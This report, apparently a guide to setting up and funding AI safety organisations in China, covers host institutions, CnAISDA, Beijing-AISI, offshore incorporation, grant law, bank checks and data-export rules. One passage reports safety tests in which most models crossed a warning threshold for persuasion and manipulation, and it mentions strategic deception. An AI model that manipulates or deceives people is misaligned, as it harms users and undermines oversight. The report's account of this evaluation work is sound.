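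A group keeps more of its own identity in a joint project with a state laboratory, because each organisation employs its own people. Their agreement should settle who pays for what, who owns the results and who can delay publication. The laboratory usually has the stronger position because it supplies the computing power and perhaps the models. The group can sign such an agreement only if it has legal status, for example as a registered company. Otherwise, its members would have to join the laboratory as employees or visiting researchers.

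A committee of an industry association has no separate legal status either. The association signs for it and keeps its money in the association's own accounts, while the people who do the work usually stay on the payroll of the member organisations. Gao, in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, reports that one such committee began with 58 organisations. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other AI companies initiated it, and its founding members include the National Internet Emergency Response Center and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A small safety group on such a committee would write reports jointly with companies whose models it might want to criticise.

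Some committees also include foreign experts. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* comes from a programme under the conference's AI committee. Its contributors and members include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, as well as Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

A named fund is a pot of money inside a registered foundation. A donor or group agrees with the foundation on the fund's purpose, how to choose grants and what fee the foundation will keep. The foundation then holds the money, signs the grant agreements and answers to the civil affairs department for how the money is spent. This arrangement suits a donor who wants to support several university laboratories more than it suits a team that needs salaries and an office. It is also awkward for a group registered as a company, because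 foundations are banned from funding profit-making activity.

| | Signs contracts | Holds the money | Employs staff | Approves publications | Approves foreign visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | University | University | University | Director, with the university on sensitive subjects | University |
| State laboratory project | Each partner | Each partner, as agreed | Each partner | Both, for joint work | Laboratory, for visits to its premises |
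| Association committee | Association | Association | Usually its members | Association | Association or the member that invites them |
| Named fund | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation or the body it funds | Foundation for the fund's own reports, grantee for research | Foundation or grantee |

If a team leaves its host, the university or foundation keeps the unspent grants, equipment and staff contracts it signed for, and it may also own the team's name and data. A team that expects to become independent later should agree with its host at the start on what it can take.

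### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shows how a body can operate almost entirely through hosts. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, its founding members fall into these groups:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
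- government-affiliated think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. Singer and colleagues point out that CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both at the university, and suggest that its prominent Tsinghua figures could form part of a secretariat if it ever creates one. Members also organise CnAISDA's events. It hosted its Paris launch in February 2025, but the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) organised it, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

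In July 2026 CnAISDA organised a closed-door meeting on testing and standards for advanced AI during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026).

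It is unconfirmed whether CnAISDA has its own legal personality. Its Chinese name means "research network", although the word "association" in its English name suggests a registered membership body. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (February 2025) called it effectively a consortium and found no clear sign that it was a formal government office. I-AIIG's account of the 2026 meeting still calls it a "collaborative network". None of these descriptions mentions a registration, a supervising unit or a legal representative. CnAISDA is therefore probably an arrangement among its members, but searching the official register of social organisations for its Chinese name would provide better evidence.

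CnAISDA brings together eight institutions, so it falls outside the association regulation's exemption for groups that work inside a single institution. If it is unregistered, that may be because officials do not regard a network of state-backed bodies as an association, or because they see no reason to object to one that has official support. Eight small independent groups that formed a similar network could not count on the same treatment.

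If CnAISDA is unregistered, it cannot sign a contract, open a bank account or act as the Chinese partner for an overseas NGO. A foreign foundation that wanted to pay for one of its workshops would then have to work with Tsinghua or another member, which would hold the money and file the activity. The foundation should check which university office has agreed to do this, because an invitation in CnAISDA's name does not commit any of its members.

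Evidence that the government supports CnAISDA has grown stronger since the launch. In early 2025, Concordia AI noted that CnAISDA claimed this support but that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. Singer and colleagues later suggested that the National Development and Reform Commission might be the department behind it. Their follow-up article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reports that a commission official has publicly confirmed the government's backing.

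CnAISDA also hosted a plenary meeting at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The Chinese security news site Secrss reports that the head of the commission's centre for innovation-driven development and Shanghai's executive vice mayor both spoke there. This is good evidence of official approval, but it does not show which department supervises CnAISDA or whether any department funds it.

The network structure also spared the government from choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing in 2024 to become China's AI safety institute. The network could include more than one of them, and each kept its own staff and budget. It offers less to small independent groups, since its founders are all established institutions. Concordia AI is not a founder, even though its work on international dialogue overlaps heavily with CnAISDA's.

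### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Concordia AI has instead worked directly with one of the network's members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the two published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes how developers can identify, test for and reduce severe risks from their most advanced models. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses a "red line", developers should not develop or release it further until they have reduced the risk.

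The two organisations also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step forward for Chinese testing, which had paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. The team used Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the work showed Chinese testing moving closer to British and American practice in its methods and the risks it covers.

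The partnership let Concordia AI take part in a large testing programme without building its own laboratory, and gave the Shanghai AI Laboratory a partner that closely follows safety practice abroad. Both names appear on the framework, but the larger institution tends to get the credit. AI Frontiers, for example, refers to "the Shanghai AI Lab framework" and "Shanghai AI Lab's findings".

The public accounts omit who paid for the work, who employed the testers, and whether either side could block publication. The power to block publication is especially important because the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own AI models. This gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing itself or its partners, though it also gives it technical knowledge that an outside tester may lack. Concordia AI has since launched a separate platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models, so joint work has not stopped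 it from publishing under its own name.

### The Beijing institute's form and funding

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is not on CnAISDA's list of founders, although its dean, Zeng Yi, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has an institute that is a CnAISDA member. The label "new type of research and development institution" narrows down Beijing-AISI's legal form only slightly, because national guidance from 2019 allows such an institution to register as a social service organisation, a public institution or a company.

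The best clue to its legal form is Liu Chao Lab's statement that Beijing's economy and information technology bureau supervises the institute. The institute may be a social service organisation, which, unlike a company, normally has a supervising unit of this kind. But it could also be a public institution, since those answer to a government body too. Its registration certificate would confirm which legal form it has.

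The institute's funding is also unclear. Liu Chao Lab lists six companies as strategic partners, including RealAI, a start-up that works on AI security, but does not say whether any of them gives money and gives no figure for city support. A similar body, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit supported by the city government and the science ministry, according to the World Robot Conference's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. The comparison suggests that Beijing-AISI also gets city money, but not how much or on what terms.

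Much of Beijing-AISI's expertise comes from other institutions. It has invited research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua and CAICT to work with it. Some of these researchers probably still work for their home institutions, so the institute could have few employees of its own even if it lists many experts.

### Where Chinese money could come from

Government research grants are the most obvious source of money for technical work, but they usually go through a researcher's institution. Beijing's natural science fund has a list of supporting institutions that can apply for and manage its grants. The list includes at least two hospitals registered as limited companies, so companies are not automatically excluded. An AI safety company would still need the fund to accept it as a supporting institution. Until then, its researchers would need to join a project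 at a university, which would hold the grant.

Local governments also support research centres directly. In May 2025 Renmin University opened a centre for AI and "smart governance" with the government of Mentougou, a district in western Beijing, according to Renmin University of China's *AI Innovation Forum Launches New Research Hub in Beijing* (2025). The Beijing city government has created a "collaborative innovation matrix" for AI safety, which includes the laboratory on safe AI that Liu Chao Lab helps run. Neither announcement includes a budget. Such support can also come as offices or computing time, which saves money but cannot be used to pay a researcher who works elsewhere.

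In March 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission announced a venture fund for new technologies, including AI. Concordia AI expects the fund to focus on development but thinks it could include some safety-related investments. A fund of this kind buys shares, so it can't invest in nonprofits.

Companies can pay for research, advice or events. The venture capital firm Qiming supported the Peking University roundtable, though the announcement does not say whether it gave money. Concordia AI has disclosed that it receives consulting fees from companies, but not the amounts. Demand for outside testing may grow. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments that the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body, had drawn up. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously and allow outside oversight. But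 they could meet much of that promise with their own staff or by hiring CAICT instead of an independent group.

Corporate and family foundations are a more promising source of money for research that has no customer. Some spend heavily on science, such as Tencent, which pledged 10 billion yuan in 2022 to a ten-year programme for basic research. Such programmes tend to favour established scientists at universities, so an AI safety professor has a much better chance than an independent policy group. A foundation may also hesitate to fund criticism of the company that created it.

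A group can also seek small donations online, but only a charity with permission to raise money from the public may run the appeal. A group without that permission can work with a charity that has it, often through a named fund. The charity runs the appeal on an approved platform, holds the donations and is responsible for how the group spends them. ICNL reports that unregistered groups find it increasingly hard to raise money at home as well as abroad.

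Few Chinese funders of AI safety or governance work are publicly known. The clearest private examples are Qiming and the unnamed clients of Concordia AI, and the clearest public ones are Beijing's city and district governments. There is no published figure for what any of them spends on this work. By contrast, the British AI safety institute began with an annual budget of £50 million. Chinese university grants and company budgets may include more money for safety, but outsiders cannot separate it from funding for other AI research. There is also no list founders can consult of Chinese foundations that regularly fund independent AI safety groups.

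### Access to policy and independent scrutiny

The strongest reason to accept a host is influence. 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese university departments and think tanks have a more direct route to government than many of their British and American counterparts, because most of the Chinese ones have some official affiliation. Singer and colleagues also describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Xue Lan chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. An independent group would have had more trouble getting a ministry to publish the same recommendation.

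There is weaker evidence that the experts behind CnAISDA influenced China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, a body of the Party's most senior leaders, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues think this may reflect the experts' influence. The timing is consistent with this, but other advisers also had access to the leadership, and economic growth remained the government's first priority for AI.

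Researchers at state institutions can discuss extreme risks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told the World AI Conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. But his warning did not accuse any Chinese company or official of a mistake. A report that a leading developer had broken its safety promises would be harder for a host institution to tolerate.

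This system is open to criticism because its members are closely connected. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which both promotes and regulates the AI industry. CAICT also tests models, belongs to CnAISDA and runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance. In July 2025 it led the release of an expanded version of the alliance's safety commitments at CnAISDA's plenary meeting. An organisation in this position has reasons not to publicise a company's failures.

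These connections can also give CAICT leverage that outsiders lack. It asked the companies that signed the 2024 commitments to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. A small independent group could not expect many replies to such a request. But the public learns little from information that companies give privately to an industry body. Researchers outside China made some of the bluntest public criticism. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that had made separate promises at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

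The critics therefore have a stronger case on public accountability than on influence. State-backed testing can still be worthwhile, since the British institute is also part of the government. The more serious problem in China is that few organisations outside the state and the developers have the money and access to check the results. Singer and colleagues found that it was sometimes unclear what tests CnAISDA's members ran and how good they were, which makes outside checks more valuable.

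A host institution can also create problems abroad. In March 2025, the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Americans may still talk to BAAI's researchers, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage cooperation because the limits on technical discussions are unclear. A safety group based at BAAI could lose an American partner over a dispute unrelated to its own work.

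An independent group can limit these drawbacks by working with a state laboratory on particular projects while keeping its own staff and some independent income. The group must still register in some form, and it is not guaranteed access to the laboratory's models. The agreement should at least set a deadline for the laboratory's comments on drafts and let the group publish its findings under its own name if the two sides disagree. Such a clause may be hard to enforce against a powerful partner, but a laboratory's refusal to discuss it suggests that the group would have little independence.

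## Holding foreign money abroad and sending it in

A group that cannot get those terms from a Chinese host may incorporate outside the mainland, especially if most of its likely donors are foreign. Singapore and Hong Kong are the obvious places. In both, founders can set up a company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits that has members instead of shareholders. Neither place requires such a company to have a supervising unit. The company can open a dollar bank account, keep its books in English and sign the standard grant agreement used by a foundation in London or Washington.

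### What an offshore company can do

An offshore nonprofit can do useful work on AI safety in China without sending any money there. It can employ researchers in Singapore, pay someone in Oxford to study Chinese AI regulation, or hold a meeting in Singapore for Chinese and American scientists. Paying for a mainland resident to travel to the meeting carries some legal risk, but the meeting itself takes place outside the mainland.

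The company still counts as an overseas NGO in the mainland, so it needs to register an office or file a temporary activity before it can operate or make payments there. A new company can only use the temporary activity route, because registering an office requires two years of work abroad.

Founders might run both a nonprofit in Singapore and a company in Beijing, with the nonprofit raising grants and paying the company for "research services". Those payments have the same problems as any purchase by an overseas NGO, and the shared founders would make it easier for the police to argue that the contract was a disguised grant. Running both is safer if the nonprofit spends its grants outside the mainland and the Beijing company supports itself with income from other clients.

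The law also covers a salary that the nonprofit pays to a researcher in Beijing, even if she works from home and has no Chinese employer. Chinese residents can generally convert up to $50,000 of foreign currency a year with little paperwork, but this foreign exchange allowance doesn't permit an overseas NGO to fund her work.

China's Enterprise Income Tax Law can treat a foreign company as a Chinese tax resident if its effective management is in China. A Singapore company whose directors all live in Beijing and run it from there could therefore face Chinese tax on its worldwide income.

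The Chinese government blocked the sale of the AI start-up Manus to Meta, even though Manus had a Singapore address. *Global China, China Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, explains that Manus presented itself as a Singapore company, but Beijing was concerned about the Chinese origin of its technology. Beijing later warned founders of AI firms against transferring talent abroad. This is weak evidence about nonprofits, which usually have no valuable product to sell. But a safety group that moved a team of engineers and its testing software from Beijing to Singapore would resemble Manus more than a group that opened an office there to organise conferences would.

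### Singapore or Hong Kong

Hong Kong is closer to the mainland than Singapore and slightly simpler for a small group to set up in. A company limited by guarantee in Hong Kong needs at least two directors, who may live anywhere, and a company secretary based in the city. Singapore requires at least one director who lives locally. Founders without a friend there usually pay a service firm for a "nominee" director, who meets this requirement but does not run the organisation.

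Charity law also slightly favours Hong Kong. An educational charity there can qualify for tax exemption even if its activities take place elsewhere. Singapore generally expects a registered charity to benefit the local community wholly or substantially, which could be difficult for a group whose main purpose is contact between China and the West. The group could still operate there as an ordinary nonprofit company, but without a charity's tax advantages.

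Singapore is an easier meeting place than Hong Kong. Since February 2024, Chinese citizens with ordinary passports have been able to visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa. A Beijing researcher needs a travel permit and an endorsement to enter Hong Kong. University staff may need their employer's permission for either trip.

The larger difference is in security law. Hong Kong's National Security Law, which China's legislature imposed in June 2020, created the offence of collusion with foreign forces, which includes giving a foreign institution state secrets or intelligence concerning national security. The most serious offences carry life imprisonment. The law also directs the authorities to strengthen their "management" of foreign nonprofits in the city.

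Hong Kong's legislature passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance in March 2024. Its definition of state secrets includes secrets about scientific and technological development if disclosing them would probably endanger national security. The ordinance also makes it an offence to work with an "external force" and use improper means to influence government policy, including that of the central government in Beijing. An external force can be a foreign government, a political party or another body with political aims. The maximum sentence for this offence is 14 years.

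Ordinary AI safety research is far from these offences. A group that publishes tests of openly available models handles no secrets, and meeting an official to recommend a safety standard involves no improper means. The risk is greater for a group that receives unpublished information from a Chinese developer and discusses it with a foreign government's AI institute. Its staff would have to judge what counts as a secret under broad definitions, and they could go to prison for a mistake.

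Since 2021, Hong Kong's tax authority has also told charities that it will not recognise bodies involved in activities against national security. Amnesty International closed its two offices in the city that year, saying that the 2020 law made it impossible to work there without fear of reprisals. Amnesty criticises governments by name, so its decision is weak evidence of the risk to a technical institute, but a policy group that expects to criticise Beijing has reason to take it seriously.

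Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 gives the government wide powers over covert foreign influence on the country's politics. The Act mainly concerns domestic affairs, so a group that studies Chinese AI policy faces less risk under it than one that uses foreign money to campaign for a new law in Singapore.

American export controls are another reason to choose Singapore over Hong Kong. The United States stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020, so a laboratory there faces the same controls on advanced chips as one in Beijing. Singapore is still treated separately, although some chip rules also apply to firms anywhere whose parent company is in China. The difference matters to a group that wants its own computing cluster for testing models, but not to one that only writes reports.

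### AI Governance Exchange

One small group, AI Governance Exchange, has published its budget and its reasons for choosing Singapore. It set out to give Western organisations a better understanding of China and to help Chinese AI developers adopt safety frameworks. Its founders are Yuanyuan (Sarah) Sun, a former machine learning engineer, and Jeffery Wang, a former policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing. In 2025 they appealed for money on Manifund, an American website where donors fund projects directly, in a post by Sun titled *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*.

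In an early copy of the appeal on Manifund, the group said it was not based in China because "Non-profits in China are tightly controlled by government". In a later version, it instead said it had chosen Singapore for independence from both American and Chinese government control. The founders did not explain the change. The two reasons are compatible, but the second is more tactful for a group that wants to work with Chinese institutions.

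The founders needed a legal entity because some funders give only to incorporated organisations and because they wanted to be paid for joint projects. They had raised nothing in the previous 12 months and were living on their savings. They planned to register a company limited by guarantee, and their set-up budget was $5,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Incorporation and legal advice | $2,000 |
| Nominee director | $1,500 |
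| Company secretary, bookkeeping and first-year audit support | $1,000 |
| Virtual registered address | $500 |

They also wanted to spend a month in Singapore. Travel, a shared office, meals and small workshops would cost $7,000, and optional stipends for two people would add $8,000, which brought the goal to $20,000. By January 2026 they had raised $12,365, enough for the set-up and the month's expenses but only $365 of the stipends. The appeal lists only planned spending, so it does not prove that the founders completed the registration. Singapore's company register would show whether they did.

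The timing also mattered because Singapore was hosting both an alignment workshop and ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in April 2025. Sun argued that the events were a rare chance for Chinese and American researchers to meet, because many could not travel to each other's countries.

The founders also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and manages a project's money. They rejected it because they wanted to be neutral and believed it would make them an American entity. A sponsored project doesn't usually register as its own company, but an American sponsor would normally have legal control of its funds, so the concern was reasonable. Incorporating in Singapore only partly addressed this concern, because the group still raised money through an American website. A Chinese official suspicious of American influence might care more about who the donors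 were than where the group was incorporated.

The appeal also claims that a Singapore group can do work that is too sensitive for Chinese organisations. This is plausible for meetings abroad and advice to Western organisations, but less convincing for the plan to educate Chinese AI companies. A training day in Beijing would probably count as an activity in the mainland, and the AI company that hosted it could not file the activity. Publishing a Chinese guide to the European Union's AI code on a website in Singapore probably would not count.

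### Concordia AI and FAR.AI in Singapore

Concordia AI has not published its reason for opening its Singapore office, but its activities suggest that it has a real programme there. It employs a project manager there, Jonathan Lee, who previously worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government. Lee co-wrote the organisation's report on AI safety in Singapore and presented it at an event with an official from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

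None of this shows whether the Singapore office receives grants, or whether it is a nonprofit whose payments to the Beijing team would fall under the Overseas NGO Law. A funder would need to know which legal entity would sign the grant agreement and where its staff would work.

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore in July 2026. In *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), chief growth officer Edward Yee praised Singapore's technical ambition, strong institutions and commitment to responsible AI. FAR.AI had already worked with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents, was testing with IMDA how persuasive chatbots can be, and had research ties with the National University of Singapore.

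FAR.AI's announcement shows that an AI safety group that moves to Singapore can find public agencies to work with and researchers to hire, which makes it easier to justify spending a grant entirely outside China. The announcement does not mention China, so it would be wrong to treat the office as a way into the mainland.

### What foreign funders must check at home

An American private foundation, a charity usually funded by one family or company, has to meet US tax rules before it makes a grant to a foreign organisation. If it doesn't, it can owe a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, and managers who knowingly approved the grant can owe 5 per cent of it, up to a limit.

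One of the foundation's two usual ways to comply is to get written advice from a qualified tax adviser that the foreign group is equivalent to an American public charity. The adviser examines the group's charter, accounts and sources of support. An AI safety group with only one or two large donors can find it hard to meet this test, because many public charities qualify by showing broad support.

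The other way is called expenditure responsibility. The foundation investigates the group before making the grant and signs an agreement that limits how the group can use the money. It then collects regular reports from the group and discloses the grant to the US tax authority. A recipient that is not a charity must keep the money in a separate fund. Donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors who recommend grants, face similar requirements when they give to foreign groups that are not equivalent to public charities.

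A Chinese state university may be simpler to fund. American rules treat foreign governments and their agencies much like public charities, as long as the grant has a charitable purpose. A foundation would still want a lawyer to confirm that the university counts as a government agency. Funding a student can be harder, because a private foundation generally needs the tax authority's advance approval of its procedure for awarding study or travel grants.

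A grant that follows these rules can still be illegal in China. An American foundation that exercises expenditure responsibility can fund even a business if the money goes to charitable work. But the same payment to a Beijing company would break the Overseas NGO Law unless a qualifying partner had filed the project. The foundation needs advice from lawyers in both countries.

American funders must also check several government lists. The Treasury's main sanctions list bars Americans from almost all dealings, including grants, with the people and organisations on it. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports, not payments. It includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

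A cash grant to BAAI is not in itself an export, and the export rules generally do not cover published research. But a funder could break these rules by knowingly paying for restricted American chips that a supplier was shipping to BAAI without a licence. Many foundations would probably refuse to fund any listed organisation, even for permitted work, because a lawyer has to review each part of the project and the grant could attract political criticism.

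The funder also has to check who owns the recipient. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it later suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. The extension could apply to a start-up that grew out of a listed laboratory, even if the start-up is not listed itself.

No major AI safety funder appears to have published a policy on whether it will make grants in mainland China. A founder therefore can't tell from public information whether a rejection reflects the quality of the project or an unwritten rule about the country. Austin Chen, who approved the AI Governance Exchange appeal for Manifund, wrote that expertise connecting AI safety to China was "sorely needed". That project was in Singapore, though, so his comment does not show that Manifund would send money to Beijing.

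### Getting money through a Chinese bank

After the foreign funder's lawyers approve a payment, the recipient's bank still has to clear it. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) makes Chinese banks responsible for checking payments from abroad. The bank asks who sent the money and why, and checks whether the paperwork matches the recipient's explanation.

The best-known rules on foreign donations come from a SAFE (2009) notice, issued in December 2009 and effective from 1 March 2010. The notice defined a donation as a gift of foreign currency between a Chinese institution and a foreign institution or individual. The Chinese text required the Chinese institution to use a special donation account and the bank to approve the documents before crediting the money.

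The requirements depended on the recipient. SAFE said it wanted to make donations easier for foundations, social organisations and other public welfare bodies, and to regulate those involving companies. A company receiving a gift from a foreign nonprofit needed a notarised donation agreement. It also had to promise the bank that the gift broke no prohibition, that any official approvals or filings were complete, and that it would follow the agreement. Gifts from foreign businesses or individuals fell under the stricter rules on capital. An overseas NGO's office could receive donation money in its account only from the NGO's headquarters.

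In 2010 these conditions burdened nonprofits registered as companies, and the Overseas NGO Law has since made them harder to meet. A company that took a grant directly from a foreign foundation could not truthfully assure the bank that it had completed the required filings.

The 2009 notice has probably been replaced. SAFE's list of the main foreign exchange rules in force on 30 June 2026 omits it but includes general guidelines from 2020 on everyday foreign exchange business. The list covers only the main rules, so the notice could still be in force. When SAFE explained the draft guidelines, it said they would merge existing rules and repeal 30 documents without changing the policy. The guidelines may therefore still contain the notice's requirements for donations.

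The special donation account may no longer exist either, because the list includes notices from 2019 and 2020 that merged some types of foreign exchange account. Before signing the grant agreement, a recipient should ask its bank which account to use and which documents to provide. If the bank rejects the payment after it arrives, the money may have to go back abroad while the parties correct the paperwork.

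Banks' general duties have grown even as SAFE has simplified the forms. The 2026 list includes rules on knowing customers, reporting risky transactions and preventing money laundering. In a September 2025 text, apparently a draft of a notice now in force, SAFE (2025) told banks to check that transactions were genuine, stop abnormal ones and report them promptly. It also allowed banks to judge unusual transactions by their substance instead of their form. This could help an honest recipient whose grant doesn't fit the standard documents, but it encourages the bank to ask whether a "consulting fee" is really a grant.

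According to a June 2020 SAFE handbook for businesses, companies needed no supporting documents for service payments of up to $50,000. For larger payments, the bank reviewed the contract or other evidence. This exemption does not change what the Overseas NGO Law requires, so an overseas NGO gains nothing by splitting a $100,000 grant into three small "fees". The pattern could also lead the bank to report the payments.

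### Four ways to spend $100,000

An American foundation with no mainland office and $100,000 for a year of AI safety work could pay for a filed project at a Beijing university, give the money to a registered social organisation in Beijing, or spend it entirely in Singapore. It could not safely hire a Beijing company directly. The Overseas NGO Law does not, however, cover an American AI company that buys a $100,000 report on Chinese AI regulation from a Beijing company with its own money and for its own use.

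The comparison uses tax rates for 2026 and these assumptions:

- The foundation or buyer pays its own lawyers from a separate budget.
- Each payment costs $100 in bank fees, and exchange rates do not change.
- Documents for a filing cost $1,000.
- The university keeps 10 per cent of what it receives.
- The Beijing company and the social organisation each spend $3,000 on accounts and administration.
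- Setting up in Singapore costs $5,000, as AI Governance Exchange budgeted.
- Each recipient spends the rest within the tax year and makes no profit.

The money left for the work includes salaries, along with the income tax and social insurance deducted from them. The university's fee is the least certain figure because each university sets its own. The delays are rough estimates that assume nobody blocks the project.

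| | Legal standing | Deductions | Delay | Left for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation funds a university project | Lawful once the university has filed it | $1,000 documents, $100 bank fee, $9,890 university fee | 3 to 6 months | $89,010 |
| AI company buys a report from a Beijing company | Lawful commercial purchase, subject to data rules | $1,050 sales taxes, $100 bank fee, $3,000 administration | 2 to 6 weeks | $95,850 |
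| Foundation gives to a social organisation | Lawful once the organisation has filed the activity | $1,000 documents, $100 bank fee, $3,000 administration | 2 to 4 months | $95,900 |
| Foundation spends everything in Singapore | Outside the Overseas NGO Law if no work or payment takes place in the mainland | $5,000 set-up, $100 bank fee | 1 to 2 months | $94,900 |

In the university project, the fee matters much more than the filing. If the university kept 20 per cent, $79,120 would remain. The delay comes mainly from preparing documents and getting the university's approval, since the law requires only 15 days between the filing and the start. Preparing the documents should take less time since November 2023, when China joined a convention that replaced embassy authentication of most American public documents with a single certificate, called an apostille.

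The Beijing company pays value added tax, a sales tax, on its fee. The calculation uses the 2026 rate for small taxpayers, which is 1 per cent. The $100,000 price includes about $990 of this tax, and local surcharges add about $60. A larger company at the standard 6 per cent rate would pay about $6,000 in tax and surcharges and have $90,900 left. Services that a client uses entirely outside China can qualify for relief, so the bill could be lower. The bank will ask for the contract because the payment is above $50,000.

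Donating to the social organisation leaves slightly more money for the work because the organisation can file the activity itself and needs no host. That comparison omits the time and cost of registering one. If the organisation already exists and has a good relationship with the authority that must approve the project, donating to it is the best of the three mainland arrangements for the foundation.

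The Singapore project avoids the filing but pays for different work. The $94,900 could fund several small meetings and a researcher living in Singapore, but it could not pay a student in Beijing to run experiments during the summer. If the foundation used an existing Singapore institute that charges a 10 per cent fee instead of setting up a company, $89,910 would remain and the work could start sooner.

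If the money arrives late in the year and the social organisation has no tax exemption, its unspent donations can be taxed as a company's can. If it had $40,000 left on 31 December, it could owe $10,000 at the standard rate, or $2,000 if it qualified for the small-company rate. The foundation can reduce this risk by paying in two instalments, as long as the filing and the grant agreement both describe them.

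## Sharing data, surveys and test results across the border

A funded project usually produces data that a partner abroad wants to see, such as survey answers, interview notes or model test results. Three laws govern most such transfers: the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 and revised from January 2026, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since late 2021. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026) describes how these laws work together. Separate rules cover surveys, software flaws and secrets. A police filing under the Overseas NGO Law makes a foreign nonprofit's project lawful but does not authorise data exports.

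The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, explained in 2022 that exporting data includes letting someone abroad open data stored in China. A Beijing group that gives a London colleague the password to its survey database has therefore exported the data, even if the colleague downloads nothing.

### Personal data

The Personal Information Protection Law covers any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, including a workshop's guest list, a recorded interview and fellowship applications. Anonymised data falls outside the law, but only if nobody can identify the people or reverse the process. Replacing names with code numbers is not enough while the group keeps the key.

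Stricter rules apply to sensitive personal data, which the law defines as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include health, religious belief, biometric data, bank accounts, movements, and anything about a child under 14. It does not list political opinions, but a survey answer that could get someone into trouble might still meet the general definition.

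The CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* of March 2024 (English text in Hao, 2024) set out which transfers need an official procedure. The thresholds depend on how many people's data the sender has exported since 1 January of the current year.

| What the sender exports | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal data of 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
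| Sensitive personal data of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary data of 1 million people or more, or sensitive data of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |

The standard contract is a fixed text that the sender signs with the foreign recipient and files with the provincial cyberspace office. For certification, an approved body examines the sender's practices and issues a certificate that lasts three years, according to Hunton's *Personal Information Protection Certification*. In a security assessment, the CAC itself decides whether the transfer may go ahead. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or telecoms networks, need an assessment to transfer even small amounts of personal data.

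Some transfers need no procedure, however many people they involve. These include transfers of data needed for a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight, hotel or visa booking, and of employee data needed to manage staff across borders. The exemptions are narrow. Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* (2026) reports that the CAC exempts guest details sent abroad to book a foreign hotel, but not details sent abroad for a Chinese hotel booking only because the company's servers are there. A Beijing group can therefore send a participant's passport details to a hotel in Singapore to book a room, but the same exemption may not let it store its whole contact list there.

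A sender that needs no procedure must still tell the people whose data it exports who will receive the data, why, and how they can exercise their rights. If it relies on consent, it needs separate consent for the export. According to Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), the CAC said in July 2026 that a signed form, a pop-up box, or a reply by email or text message counts as separate consent, but blanket consent does not. The sender must also assess how the transfer would affect those people and keep a record of the assessment.

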